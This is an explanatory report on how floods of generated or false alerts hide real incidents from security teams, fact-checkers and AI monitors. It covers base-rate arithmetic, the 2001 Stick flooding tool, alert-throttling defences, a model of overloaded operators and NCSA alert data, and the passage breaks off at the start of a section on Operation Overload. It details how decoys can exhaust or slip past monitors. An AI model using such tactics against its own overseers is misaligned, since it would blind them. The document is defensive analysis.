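# Synthetic noise as camouflage: how floods of generated content hide real incidents from investigators and monitors

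## How reviewers find incidents, and how noise stops them

Synthetic noise is software-generated material, today mostly made with AI models, that adds to the load of people or programs looking for real harm. It may be text, images, audio, video or records, such as a report of a bug that does not exist or a photograph of damage that never happened. The noise acts as camouflage when reviewers spend their time on it and miss a real incident, meaning a harmful event they are there to find, or find it too late. Sometimes an adversary sends the noise for this purpose, but often it hides incidents without anyone intending it to.

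Computer security teams have struggled with floods of alarms for decades, since before generative AI, and most of the concepts and measurements come from them. Fraud teams, content moderators, fact-checkers and the people who oversee AI systems work in much the same way, so the same concepts apply to them, though the numbers may differ.

### From item to investigation

A detector flags some incoming items, such as log entries, payments, uploads or messages, and people report others. Triage, a quick first sorting, determines which of these get a full investigation and in what order. Investigators then examine as many as they have time for. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes this path in a security operations centre, the unit that monitors an organisation's computers. Detection tools raise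 alerts. Software filters out the ones that look harmless, ranks the rest and groups alerts that seem to belong to a single attack. Junior analysts do the triage and pass serious cases to more senior ones.

An incident can be missed at any step. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes the theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. A detection tool that Target had bought for $1.6 million detected the thieves' software and raised an alarm. The security team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

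A few quantities describe how well the path works. The base rate is the share of all incoming items that are real incidents. Recall is the share of real incidents that the detector flags. A false positive is a harmless item that it flags as an incident, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real incidents. Review capacity is the number of items that a team can examine properly in a given time. People who monitor AI systems often set this capacity in advance as an audit budget, which is the largest share of activity that a monitor may send on for costly review.

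Even specialists mix up different measures of false alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) collects definitions of "false alarm rate" from published security papers. Some researchers divide the number of false alarms by the number of harmless items, and others divide it by the total number of alarms. A few count missed attacks, which are not alarms.

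When incidents are rare, a detector can flag a very small share of harmless items and still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose that 1,000,000 items arrive in a day, 10 of them real incidents, and that the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 9 of the 10 incidents and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless items. Only 9 of its roughly 1,009 alerts are real, a precision of about 0.9%.

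A team that can review 1,009 alerts a day still finds all 9 real ones. At 12 alerts per analyst-hour, the pace Erbacher assumes, this takes 84 hours of work a day, which requires ten to eleven people working eight-hour days.

Now an adversary sends in 9,000 decoys, items made to look like incidents so that they draw review away from a real one, and each of them triggers the detector. The queue grows to 10,009 alerts. The team still reviews 1,009, and if it picks them at random it can expect to find

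9 × 1,009 ÷ 10,009 ≈ 0.9

real incidents. On nearly four days in ten it will find none. Nobody has touched the detector, which still flags 9 incidents in 10 and still errs on one ordinary item in a thousand. The decoys add less than 1% to the day's traffic. The adversary has to outnumber the alerts, which is far easier than outnumbering the items.

Picking at random represents triage that cannot distinguish decoys from other alerts. If triage could quickly discard 90% of the decoys without losing a real incident, 1,909 alerts would remain and the team would find between four and five of the nine incidents. If the decoys looked more alarming than the real incidents and the team took the most alarming alerts first, it would find none. The example is also optimistic because it assumes that reviewers correctly judge every alert they open. In a 2026 field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their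 Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, twelve employees of a security operations centre judged alarms from their own centre and got 83% of them right.

### The base-rate argument

The reasoning behind the example comes from research on intrusion detection, the automated search of computer logs and network traffic for break-ins. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gave an early version, and *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gave the full one. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy and forgetting how rare its target is. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

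Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users. Its computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions happen daily, each leaving traces in about ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.002%. One security officer, who has other duties too, answers the alarms. Bayes' theorem then gives the precision:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

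Nearly all records are harmless, so the last term is practically equal to the false-positive rate, and precision is low unless that rate is about as small as the base rate. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. If recall falls to 70%, precision is still 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. The anomaly detectors of the time, which flag whatever is unusual, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. A stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate but also lowers recall.

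Axelsson acknowledged most of the assumptions behind his argument. The base rate is an informed guess. Every case is a yes-or-no decision about one kind of intrusion, in fixed units of ten records. He extrapolated the officer's limited patience with false alarms from studies of power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had tested this in computer security.

A detector's false-positive rate may depend on the harmless activity it has to sort through, which matters for camouflage. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors that look for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) hijacked by an attacker. Attacks made up 2% of all runs in each test, but one detector's precision was 11.7% when the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all of a kind that is hard to tell from an attack. On a mixture of the two,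 the detector raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.

In the worked example, the adversary does the same thing on purpose by sending decoys. Counted among the harmless items, as they should be, the decoys raise the false-positive rate from 0.1% to about 1%. Axelsson treated harmless traffic as a given, but an adversary who sends decoys creates part of it.

Axelsson also mostly left the size of the workforce out of the calculation, and Erbacher included it. If an organisation receives 2.5 terabytes of network traffic a day, a figure from 2011, and its detector wrongly flags 0.37% of packets (the small units in which data travel), it gets about 443,000 false alerts an hour and needs nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. Nobody would run a security team that way, and Erbacher acknowledges that counting whole sessions instead of packets would produce fewer false alerts. The result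 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but a workforce of anything like that size would be unworkable.

### What fills a real queue

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), analysed 115 million network alerts from the security team of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The team received an average of about 134,000 alerts a day between 2018 and 2020, and about 25,000 a day between late 2020 and mid-2022. In the later period an automatic blocking system dealt with almost half, which left nearly 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If all nine did nothing else for eight hours, at Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour each, they would get through 864, or about 6%.

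Of the 14.4 million alerts in the later period, 1,114 (0.01%) were related to successful attacks, and 1,101 of those came from a single break-in in November 2021. Another 27% came from failed attempts. The largest group, 49%, were what security staff call benign triggers, where the alert is correct but the activity has a legitimate explanation. The researchers could not determine the cause of the remaining 24%. These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network, and a bank's might be quite different.

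A false report differs from a true but trivial one. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer who sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes data, so every sale sets off a false alarm about an attack on the database. A warning that a computer runs an outdated version of Java is usually true, but the organisation may already know about it and have accepted it. Another analyst said that 99% of the alarms were false positives, and Alahmadi and colleagues found that most of these were true but trivial.

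The same category appears in AI monitoring. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that watches AI agents inside a company and, after two rounds of automatic screening, passes suspicious sessions to human analysts. The analysts labelled 34% of the alerts true, 49% false and 17% true but not malicious. Most of that 17% came from the company's own security testers. The 34% precision is far above the 2% in Axelsson's scenario at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and the automatic screening probably explains much of the difference. Precision doesn't measure how many incidents the screening discarded.

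True but trivial reports take up review capacity just as false ones do, and a reviewer who checks only whether reports are genuine won't filter them out.

### Four ways in which noise hides an incident

People use "drowning in noise" to describe at least four different effects, and a remedy for one can be useless against another or make it worse.

Overload happens when reviewers run out of capacity, so the detector flags a real incident and the alert sits in the queue unopened. The worked example is a case of pure overload. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models the deliberate form, in which an attacker launches many feints to exhaust the operators of an industrial plant and hides real attacks among them. In the paper's illustration, the attacker repeatedly tries to log in to a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The results come from simulations,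 not observed attacks. Overload doesn't always show up as a backlog. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review of AI output becomes nominal when volume stays above capacity, because people keep approving what they no longer have time to scrutinise.

Dilution spreads wrongdoing over many items so that no single one crosses the detector's threshold. The queue may be no longer than usual, and extra reviewers would not help because the incident never reaches them. The Illinois data contain an imperfect example. About a month before the 2021 break-in, the same attacker scanned at least 175 machines on five separate days. The scans raised five alerts, too weak a signal to attract attention. The example is imperfect because the scans did raise alerts, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that the attacker spaced them out to escape notice. Lowering the threshold can counter dilution, but it also lets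 in more false positives, which can overload the team.

Reviewers become desensitised when they have time to check alerts but no longer believe them. Axelsson expected this even where one officer could easily check every alarm, if most alarms were false. According to Axelsson, security specialists have long known that an intruder should try to get round an alarm system during working hours, because staff who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax if it goes off.

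The experimental evidence on whether false alarms desensitise people is mixed, and much of it comes from driving simulators. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* reports earlier research in which false alerts damaged a system's credibility and made people less likely to comply with later ones. But in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, drivers ignored the warnings whether or not they were reliable, and the paper cites other studies in which compliance hardly changed with the rate of false alarms. False alerts probably do desensitise people, but no one knows how many it takes in an office rather than a car.

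The problem also has an institutional form, which may matter more. Ndichu and colleagues list the habits of analysts under constant noise: they suppress whole classes of alerts, skim by severity, and rely on the severity scores their tools assign. Each habit creates a blind spot that a capable attacker can use. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examines how such a habit becomes policy when a team writes an exception into the detection rule. While triage decides about one alert, an exception removes every later alert of that kind, including those from a real attack, and stays in force after the noise has gone.

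An investigator who finds the right file may still dismiss it as a fake. This suspicion is reasonable where convincing fakes are common, and software often cannot settle it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) considers a detector that catches 90% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. If 1% of all images are synthetic, only about 48% of the images it flags are synthetic. An image that it does not flag may still be synthetic, because it may come from a generator the detector was not trained on. Investigators may doubt real evidence even when they have few files to review, because everybody knows how easy faking has become.

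### Decoys and incidental floods

An incidental flood is a volume of items that overloads reviewers even though nobody sent it to hide anything. It can hide an incident as effectively as a deliberate flood, because 9,000 extra alerts add just as much to the review queue whether they are decoys or honest mistakes.

Volunteers maintain much open-source software and review changes that outsiders propose. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 294 projects with more than 2 million proposed changes and reported issues. In 2025 the number of proposals rose, and the share that maintainers accepted from one-time contributors fell 18% below what earlier trends predicted. Maintainers blamed people who use AI to collect bounties or pad their résumés. At curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, the share of security reports that were valid fell to about one in twenty.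 The evidence for AI's role is the timing of the change and what maintainers said. The study measured rejected work, which shows the strain on reviewers. It did not measure missed attacks, so it doesn't show that any got past them.

What happens next depends on the senders' intent. If people are sending poor reports in the hope of a reward, a project that stops paying bounties will probably see fewer of them. An adversary can time decoys to coincide with the real attack, make them resemble it, and change them when defenders adapt. Decoys take effort to make, but an attacker can hide in an incidental flood without that effort. One commenter in a forum that Afroz and colleagues studied warned that some people were building up realistic contributor profiles in order to attack the software supply chain later. The warning is a concern rather than a finding, but it describes how an attacker could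 benefit from a flood without sending any decoys.

### What generation by AI changes

None of the four effects needs AI. What AI alters is the price, the variety and the staying power of the noise.

A plausible contribution to a software project once required knowledge of the project and sustained work, which limited how many people submitted, as Afroz and colleagues point out. Limited resources also restrain attackers. In Huang and Zhu's simulations, the most destructive campaigns of feints take more resources than the attacker gains, a result they call the attacker's dilemma, and this restraint weakens when feints become easier to produce.

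The simplest defence against a flood of false reports is to merge duplicates. In *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Tedesco and Aickelin (2008) countered tools that flood a detector with false alerts partly by merging identical alerts and keeping a count, so that a thousand copies take up one line. Generated reports are harder to merge because each can have its own wording, names and details.

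Synthetic noise can also increase the time it takes to disprove each item. Reviewers of security reports have relied on surface cues, such as clumsy writing or a garbled technical claim, to reject bad reports quickly. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) predicts that these cues will stop working as language models improve. Reviewers would then have to check the evidence itself, for instance by running the code that supposedly demonstrates a flaw. Because a team has limited hours, slower checks reduce the number of items it can review. If each decoy in the worked example takes twice as long to dismiss as an ordinary alert, the team gets through about 530 alerts instead of 1,009, and the expected number of real incidents it finds falls from 0.9 to about 0.5.

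Scientific journals face the same pressure, even without an apparent adversary. Submissions to arXiv, the main online archive for research papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, rose by 14.3% in 2025, according to *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which argues that the features editors use for a first screening may be becoming less reliable signs of quality. AI can also help reviewers by taking over routine checks and turning away weak papers before a person sees them. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models both effects and finds that review gets faster only if the capacity AI adds exceeds the load from the extra papers it helps produce. Otherwise, delays grow. In the model, authors submit when they expect to gain more from reaching a human reviewer than they spend producing the paper, so better initial screening discourages some of them. But a sender of decoys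 gains as soon as a reviewer opens one, and aims to have it rejected only after a careful reading.

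## Alert floods against network intrusion detection

Software that produces false alarms in bulk has existed since at least March 2001, when the FBI publicly warned about one such program, called Stick.

### The warning about Stick

Coretez Giovanni of the American security company Endeavor Systems wrote Stick. Posting as Cortez (2001) in a mailing-list thread headed *Re: Stick DOS*, Giovanni described the program on 8 March as a stress test for intrusion detectors. It made a detector raise large numbers of alarms that seemed to come from many different senders. During testing, one commercial product, RealSecure, had switched itself off. Giovanni had sent the code to RealSecure's manufacturer, Internet Security Systems, and planned to publish it after other manufacturers had had a couple of months to adapt.

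A week later the National Infrastructure Protection Center, the FBI's cyber-crime division, warned that an attacker might first disable a detector with a flood of false positives and then break in through an unrelated weakness. It said it was still checking the information and did not name the tool or the products at risk. Krebs (2001), in *Intrusion Detection Systems*, connected the warning with Stick, a tool that a group called 8th Port was offering to lend to manufacturers.

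The warning became controversial. ZDNet's *stick causes an anti hacking panic* called it vague and reported that some people attributed it to bureaucratic panic. SANS's *NewsBites* (2001), a newsletter for security staff, reported that Giovanni had given the code to the National Security Agency and postponed its release from 15 March to July. Alan Paller, one of the newsletter's editors, defended the FBI, pointing out that critics had complained for two years that it was slow to share information. He had little sympathy for a programmer who threatened to release an attack that nobody could properly fix. In *IDS Stress Test Utility called 'Stick'*, a mailing-list editor writing as security curmudgeon (2001) objected that a news story had called the tool's makers malicious even though they had shared it only with manufacturers.

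Specialists also disagreed about how new and how dangerous Stick was. Brumley (2001), replying to Giovanni in the same thread, thought Stick sounded very similar to a tool Brumley had already written, and compared flooding a detector to ringing a neighbour's doorbell and running away. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, reported the weakness in Snort, a free detector, and argued that it extended easily to other detectors. Habu (2001), in *Is Stick not dangerous?*, had read that Snort's creator, Martin Roesch, rated the risk as very low. But when Habu tested Stick against Snort, Snort crashed in about 20 seconds.

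Some of this disagreement probably arose because a flood can cause two different failures. The FBI worried that the detector might stop working, while Giovanni, in *Fun with Packets*, described an attack on "the human processes that support intrusion detection". Manufacturers can repair a detector that crashes, and Internet Security Systems soon issued two fixes for RealSecure. But a detector that survives the flood keeps raising alerts, so the repair can leave analysts with more false alarms to read.

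### Why a detector raises alarms on request

Snort and most detectors of its time compare network traffic with a list of patterns, known as signatures, each describing what a known attack looks like. When traffic matches a signature, the detector raises an alert. A match shows only that the traffic looks like the attack. The target may not run the software that the attack exploits, and the sender may not care whether the attack works. Anyone who knows the signatures can therefore trigger alerts with harmless traffic.

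Snort's patterns are public. Keeping the patterns secret helps other products only a little, because outsiders can work out much of what a detector reacts to by studying it.

Snort's developers responded to Stick by making version 1.8 keep track of connections and ignore traffic that did not belong to one. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2013) compares this to a telephone call in which the attacker has to find a valid number, dial it and wait for someone to answer before talking. Each false alert therefore takes more work to produce. The defense can't cover every case, because some real attacks need no connection and the detector has to watch for those too.

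An operator can also narrow the patterns, for instance by ignoring attacks on a program unless they target a machine that runs it. This shortens the queue, but the operator no longer learns about attempts on machines that don't run the program.

Giovanni proposed that a detector should check whether the events before and after an alarm confirm it. In a discussion with Roesch about false positives, Berry (2003) made the related criticism that security specialists wrongly assumed they could recognise something as large as a break-in from individual packets. Both points lead towards correlation, which means joining alerts into an account of what happened before deciding what they mean.

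### Limiting the flow without losing the story

Tedesco and Aickelin thought nobody could prevent alert floods entirely, so they aimed to make a successful one demand too many resources from attackers. They ruled out simply hiring more analysts. Few organisations could afford ten times the staff, who would usually read fewer than ten times the alerts because they have to coordinate their work.

Their first component is a token bucket, a standard device for limiting the flow of data. The filter produces tokens at a fixed rate and stores them in a bucket of fixed size. Each alert that passes uses up one token. The bucket fills up in quiet periods, so a short burst of alerts passes untouched. A flood soon empties the bucket, and alerts then pass only as fast as new tokens appear.

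To test the token bucket filter, Tedesco and Aickelin replayed a flood of 587,482 packets in 80 seconds, recorded at a hacking contest. Without the filter, their detector raised 300,299 alerts. With a filter that gained one token a second and held up to ten, it raised 109. The log shrank from about 472 megabytes to 172 kilobytes. A flood twice as dense would have added almost nothing to it, because the token rate stays the same.

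The filter protects the detector's storage and processing, but it does not select alerts by importance. In the recorded flood, about 3,750 alerts arrived every second, with one token available to let one of them through. A real alert of the same kind arriving during the flood would have had roughly one chance in 3,750 of getting through. Tedesco and Aickelin acknowledge that this kind of throttling can help an attacker hide.

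They therefore suggest merging the surplus alerts into one with a count, instead of discarding them. If the alerts are identical, this loses only their arrival times, and storing those too raises the log from 172 to 755 kilobytes. If the attacker varies the contents, the operator must either save the variations or lose them. A real attack that resembles the decoys only adds one to the count.

Correlation is meant to solve this. It relies on an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take from one position to the next. Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation*, introduce the idea with a house burglary. To leave by the front door with the television, a burglar must first get into the garden and then into the house, perhaps through a back window. In a computer network, each step is an attack on a particular weakness in a particular machine, and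 the graph records what the step requires and what it makes possible. Software can draw the graph from a scan of the network's weaknesses.

The program matches each incoming alert to a step in the graph and links it to any alerts for earlier steps. If one step has no alert, the program can treat it as undetected and continue. Many correlation programs compare only recent alerts, so an attacker can keep an early step's alerts from being compared by sending enough noise after it. The version that Tedesco and Aickelin adopted from other researchers' earlier work avoids this by keeping the latest alert for every step, however old it is.

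In the full design from Tedesco and Aickelin's paper on strategic throttling, every step in the graph has its own token bucket. A flood of one kind of alert empties only one bucket, so an alert about a different step still gets through. Alerts that fit nowhere in the graph pass through separate buckets, one for each pattern. With buckets that gained two tokens a second and held up to twenty, the design cut the recorded flood from 300,741 alerts to 696.

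The program has three limitations. It treats all alerts about the same step as interchangeable, which Tedesco and Aickelin call unrealistic but acceptable. It needs a complete graph, because the leftover buckets give only cruder protection against attacks that use a weakness missing from the graph. An adversary who spreads decoys over many steps gets more of them through, because each step has its own allowance.

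The test measured only volume. The recording contained no multi-step attack, so Tedesco and Aickelin added some plausible consequences to the graph by hand and could not check whether a real intrusion would have survived the filtering. The 696 alerts came from just 80 seconds of traffic. At Erbacher's pace of 12 alerts an hour, one analyst would need 58 hours to read them all, unless the graph let the analyst dismiss alerts in groups.

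### A model of the overloaded operator

Tedesco and Aickelin treated the operator as a channel of fixed capacity. Huang and Zhu modelled the operator in more detail and called the attack "informational denial of service". It overwhelms human attention with alerts, much as an ordinary denial-of-service attack overwhelms a computer with traffic.

In the model, feints and real attacks arrive one after another at random intervals, and whether the next one is a feint can depend on whether the last one was. The operator sees only a category label that the triage software assigns, not the attack's type or true target. The label can record where the alert came from, how urgent it is, how hard it is to inspect, how likely the attack is to succeed and how much damage it could do. An alert labelled as highly critical is more likely to be real, but feints can receive the same label.

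The operator inspects one alert at a time. Each alert that arrives during an inspection adds to the operator's stress, and beyond a certain number of arrivals the operator works less efficiently, so a minute of inspection counts as less than a minute of effective time. The operator may also drop the current alert for a new one. An inspection ends in a verdict only if the operator has put in enough effective time and can tell a feint from a real attack. Otherwise the alert goes back into the queue.

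For one simple case Huang and Zhu derive a formula. Suppose that alerts arrive at random at an average rate β, that judging an alert takes a time d, and that the operator switches to every new alert as soon as it becomes visible. Suppose also that the software hides the next m alerts whenever an inspection begins. The operator finishes the inspection if no more than m alerts arrive within the time d, and the probability of reaching a verdict is

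p × e^(−βd) × (1 + βd + (βd)²/2! + … + (βd)^m/m!)

where p is the chance that the operator can judge the alert at all, given enough time.

This formula depends on the alert rate and the inspection time only through their product βd, the average number of alerts that arrive while the operator is judging one. Huang and Zhu call this the product principle of attention. Doubling the alert rate does the same harm as doubling the time it takes to judge each alert. The table shows the formula's results for an operator who never misjudges an alert (p = 1).

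| Average arrivals during one inspection (βd) | No alerts hidden | One hidden | Two hidden | Three hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 74% | 92% | 98% |
| 2 | 14% | 41% | 68% | 86% |
| 4 | 2% | 9% | 24% | 43% |

An adversary who doubles both the flow of alerts and the time each one takes to judge moves the operator from the top row to the bottom one. The share of inspections that end in a verdict falls from 37% to 2%, even though no alert is hidden. Generated decoys can do both, since they are easy to multiply and can be slow to disprove.

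Huang and Zhu propose deliberately hiding some alerts. The software would make them less noticeable, with no sound or in a pale colour, so that the operator can finish inspecting the current one. A learning algorithm decides how many to mute for each category label, based on the results of the operator's earlier inspections. An operator who inspects one alert and ignores the next three is much more likely to judge it correctly, but three-quarters of the alerts get no inspection in real time, and the real attack may be among them. Muting also can't reduce the share of failed inspections below the share that the operator would be unable to judge even with unlimited time.

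The results come entirely from simulation. Huang and Zhu set a cost of $300 for every alert left without a verdict and a reward of $100 or $500 for identifying a real attack, depending on whether it threatened data centres or physical equipment. They measured risk as the total expected cost over time. Muting reduced risk by 20% for highly critical alerts about physical equipment, from about $1,527 to $1,221, and by about 16% for alerts with the other three labels. The best policy was always to mute the next three alerts, the most the simulation allowed, so a longer pause might have reduced risk further.

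Most of the other inputs are estimates from earlier literature. Alerts arrive every 6 to 15 seconds on average, and the operator needs about 20 seconds to judge a highly critical real attack. An alert takes five minutes at Erbacher's pace. No human operator took part, so the 20% is what muting achieves if people behave as the model assumes.

Sending more feints and real attacks raises the defender's risk but also the attacker's costs, which Huang and Zhu call the attacker's dilemma. Its severity depends on the price of a feint. In the simulation, a real attack costs 4 cents and the attacker has $270 to spend in a day. If a feint costs half as much as a real attack, the attacker does the most harm with a roughly equal mixture of the two. If it costs a tenth as much, risk rises steadily with the share of feints, and muting no longer reduces the risk once feints make up more than 80% of the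 total. Cheap generation would produce the conditions in which muting fails. The prices are also assumptions, but the direction of the effect seems robust, with less to gain from helping a single operator concentrate as feints get cheaper.

### Eleven attacks among 115 million alerts

Yang and colleagues had both incident reports and alerts from the security team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), so they could measure how much noise surrounds actual attacks, which simulation can't show. The reports describe 227 successful attacks between 2002 and 2022, and 11 of these fall between 2018 and 2022, the period the alerts cover.

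In the later part of that period, 7.1 million of the centre's alerts were correct but had harmless explanations. About 2.7 million came from outside firms that tested the centre's security with its knowledge, and another 2.6 million were notices that the logging system had failed. Some 1.4 million arose because partner organisations kept websites on the centre's machines, which looks much like a sign of a break-in. Two analysts had to help the researchers identify these causes, because little of this had been written down. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a member of the security team had set up without documenting it.

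Of the alerts that the team's outside testers caused, 92% concerned Log4j, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in late 2021. The testers produced about 2.5 million alerts that looked like attempts to exploit the flaw, just when the team had most reason to watch for real ones.

For five of the attacks Yang and colleagues could set the alerts that the attack caused beside all the alerts of the same day.

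| Attack | Alerts from the attack | All alerts that day | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen account, used for scanning | 22 | 163,878 | 0.013% |
| Previously unknown flaw, used for scanning | 18 | 124,154 | 0.014% |
| Open port, used to attack others | 12 | 17,946 | 0.067% |
| Badly configured database, used for scanning | 1,101 | 17,839 | 6.2% |
| Internal account, used to mine cryptocurrency | 1 | 24,921 | 0.004% |

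The team found all five through the network monitor, even where the attack caused a single alert among nearly 25,000. It found two more attacks the same way, but their alerts have since disappeared from the logs. Account owners or other outside parties discovered the remaining four, for which the monitor had raised no relevant alert. In three of these, the intruder had stolen a small amount of data or sent a few phishing messages, which is hardly visible in network traffic.

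So in the known cases, attacks went unnoticed because the detector missed them, not because analysts overlooked them in the queue. This should only partly reassure a security team, because the comparison includes only attacks that somebody eventually found. An intrusion that the noise hid permanently would have no incident report, and any alerts it triggered would be among the 3.4 million whose cause the researchers could not determine.

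Noise can delay a discovery without preventing it. In the database attack of November 2021, the intruder got in at 3:42 a.m., and the first alert followed two minutes later, when the compromised machine began to scan others. An analyst recognised the attack at 7:11 and cut the machine off. Across the incident reports, discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m. and on Mondays, when the full team was at work. Attacks began more often outside working hours. Yang and colleagues found no evidence that attackers chose those hours deliberately, and the attackers may have lived in other time zones.

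The same attack also shows that noise can reveal an intruder. The average machine at the centre caused 0.14 alerts in four hours, while the compromised one caused 1,100. If the intruder had kept quiet after getting in, the team might not have noticed for a long time.

This machine stood out because it caused so many alerts, but the other attacks caused fewer, so Yang and colleagues looked for a subtler signal. They ranked every type of alert by rarity, then scored each machine each day by adding up the ranks of the different types it had caused, so that an unusual combination of rare alerts produced a high score. All three attacks for which they had enough data, including the one that caused a single alert, scored far above ordinary machines.

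This is a promising way to order a queue, but the evidence comes from only three attacks, and the researchers chose the measure after looking at the data. An attacker could also manipulate it with decoys that set off many different rare alerts on an innocent machine, which would push that machine to the top of the list. If the attacker kept this up, the rare types would stop being rare.

Merging alerts can also discard information that investigators need, as happened at the centre. To keep the volume down, its monitor combined all the scans from one sender into a single alert and left out the list of scanned machines. As a result, the researchers could identify the target for only 7.5 million of 14.4 million alerts. They recovered many of the missing targets from the network's connection records, which expanded the alerts to 49 million and the number of known targets from about 18,000 to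 69,000. The centre deletes those records after two years. An investigation takes 53 days on average, and one took 253, so most would finish in time, but the evidence might already be gone if the intrusion was old.

### Deliberate floods and ordinary noise

It is unclear how often intruders have used a flood to cover a break-in. The FBI warned in 2001 that a hacker might do this. Tedesco and Aickelin tested their defence on a flood from a contest, and Huang and Zhu illustrated theirs with an imagined attack on a power plant. None of them cites a named breach in which an intruder's decoys caused defenders to miss the real attack. Nothing in Yang and colleagues' account of the 11 attacks at NCSA suggests that the attackers sent decoys.

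Ordinary overload is much better documented. In the autumn of the year Stick appeared, the system administrators' magazine ;login: (2001) introduced an article whose author was getting tens of thousands of Snort alerts a day, even after carefully trimming the patterns. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 2,303 security staff in which 51% felt that alert volume overwhelmed their team and 55% lacked full confidence in their ability to prioritise alerts. In 2013, staff at Target left a correct alarm unanswered, and the thieves apparently did not need to add any noise.

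Deliberate floods may really be uncommon. A flood reveals that something is going on, and a careful intruder usually prefers to go unnoticed. It is also often unnecessary. The person who mined cryptocurrency at NCSA had the cover of nearly 25,000 other alerts without creating a flood. In early 2018, a new variant of Mirai, malicious software that takes over poorly protected devices, scanned the centre so heavily that daily alerts reached exceptional levels. Those alerts would have given cover to anyone who broke in during those weeks.

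But the record would also look like this if some floods had worked, because investigators can recognise a decoy only after they find the attack it was covering. Security teams see failed attempts all the time (NCSA blocked 3.9 million in the later period, most of them scans) and have little reason to ask whether one was meant to distract them. The incident reports that Yang and colleagues studied describe how the intruder got in and what damage followed, so they could easily omit a diversion that the investigators never suspected.

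### Software that does the triage

Software could filter alerts when people don't have time to read them all, but NCSA's figures show how hard that is. At Erbacher's pace, the team could read only about 6% of the alerts left after automatic blocking. Software would have to discard the other 94%, or some 7.5 million over the later period, before people saw them. The two quieter attacks caused 13 alerts between them in that period.

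The software is less likely to miss an attack that causes many alerts. Suppose that it keeps 95% of the alerts that belong to real attacks, and that its mistakes are independent. An attack that causes 12 alerts would almost certainly leave at least one in the queue, but the software would miss the cryptocurrency miner, which causes a single alert, one time in twenty. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because software that misjudges one alert is likely to misjudge others like it.

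Yang and colleagues point out that most researchers train and test such software on public collections of network traffic in which every item is either benign or an attack. The attacks are usually simulated and are far more common than in real traffic. Real queues consist largely of alerts about failed attacks and correct alerts with harmless explanations. Labelling these as malicious teaches the model to raise even more alerts that nobody needs, while labelling them as benign teaches it to ignore the patterns that a successful attack would show. Yang and colleagues recommend a separate label for each of these two kinds of alert, and tests in which only about one alert in 10,000 belongs to a real attack.

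Recent systems have made progress in shortening the queue of alerts. At the company that uses ADR to watch its AI agents, about a third of the alerts that reached analysts were true, a higher proportion than at NCSA. That result comes from everyday operation. A test against deliberate floods would have to plant real attacks among decoys made to resemble them and count how many of the attacks the software passed on to analysts.

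Sheer volume would also matter less against such software than against a human team, because a program doesn't get tired and an organisation can buy computing power faster than it can train analysts. The adversary would do better to send fewer decoys and make each one good enough to pass the screening. Analysts used to a queue in which a third of the alerts are true would then have to judge these decoys by hand, and their team may by then have shrunk to fit the shorter queue.

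## Operation Overload: fake stories sent to fact-checkers

Fact-checking offers a strong candidate for the deliberate use of decoys, which has few documented cases in network security. Since at least August 2023, a pro-Russian campaign has sent fabricated news stories to newsrooms and fact-checkers and asked them to verify them. The news agency AFP and Antibot4Navalny, a group of Russian activists, described part of the campaign in January 2024 and called it Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting dolls. The Finnish company CheckFirst and its partner Reset Tech then discovered the same stories were also arriving by email, and named the whole campaign Operation Overload.

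For a fact-checker, an incident is a false story that many people are starting to believe. Fact-checkers can investigate only a few stories a day, and which ones they choose depends a good deal on how widely each seems to have spread. The people behind Operation Overload fake both the stories and the signs that they are spreading.

### From fabrication to inbox

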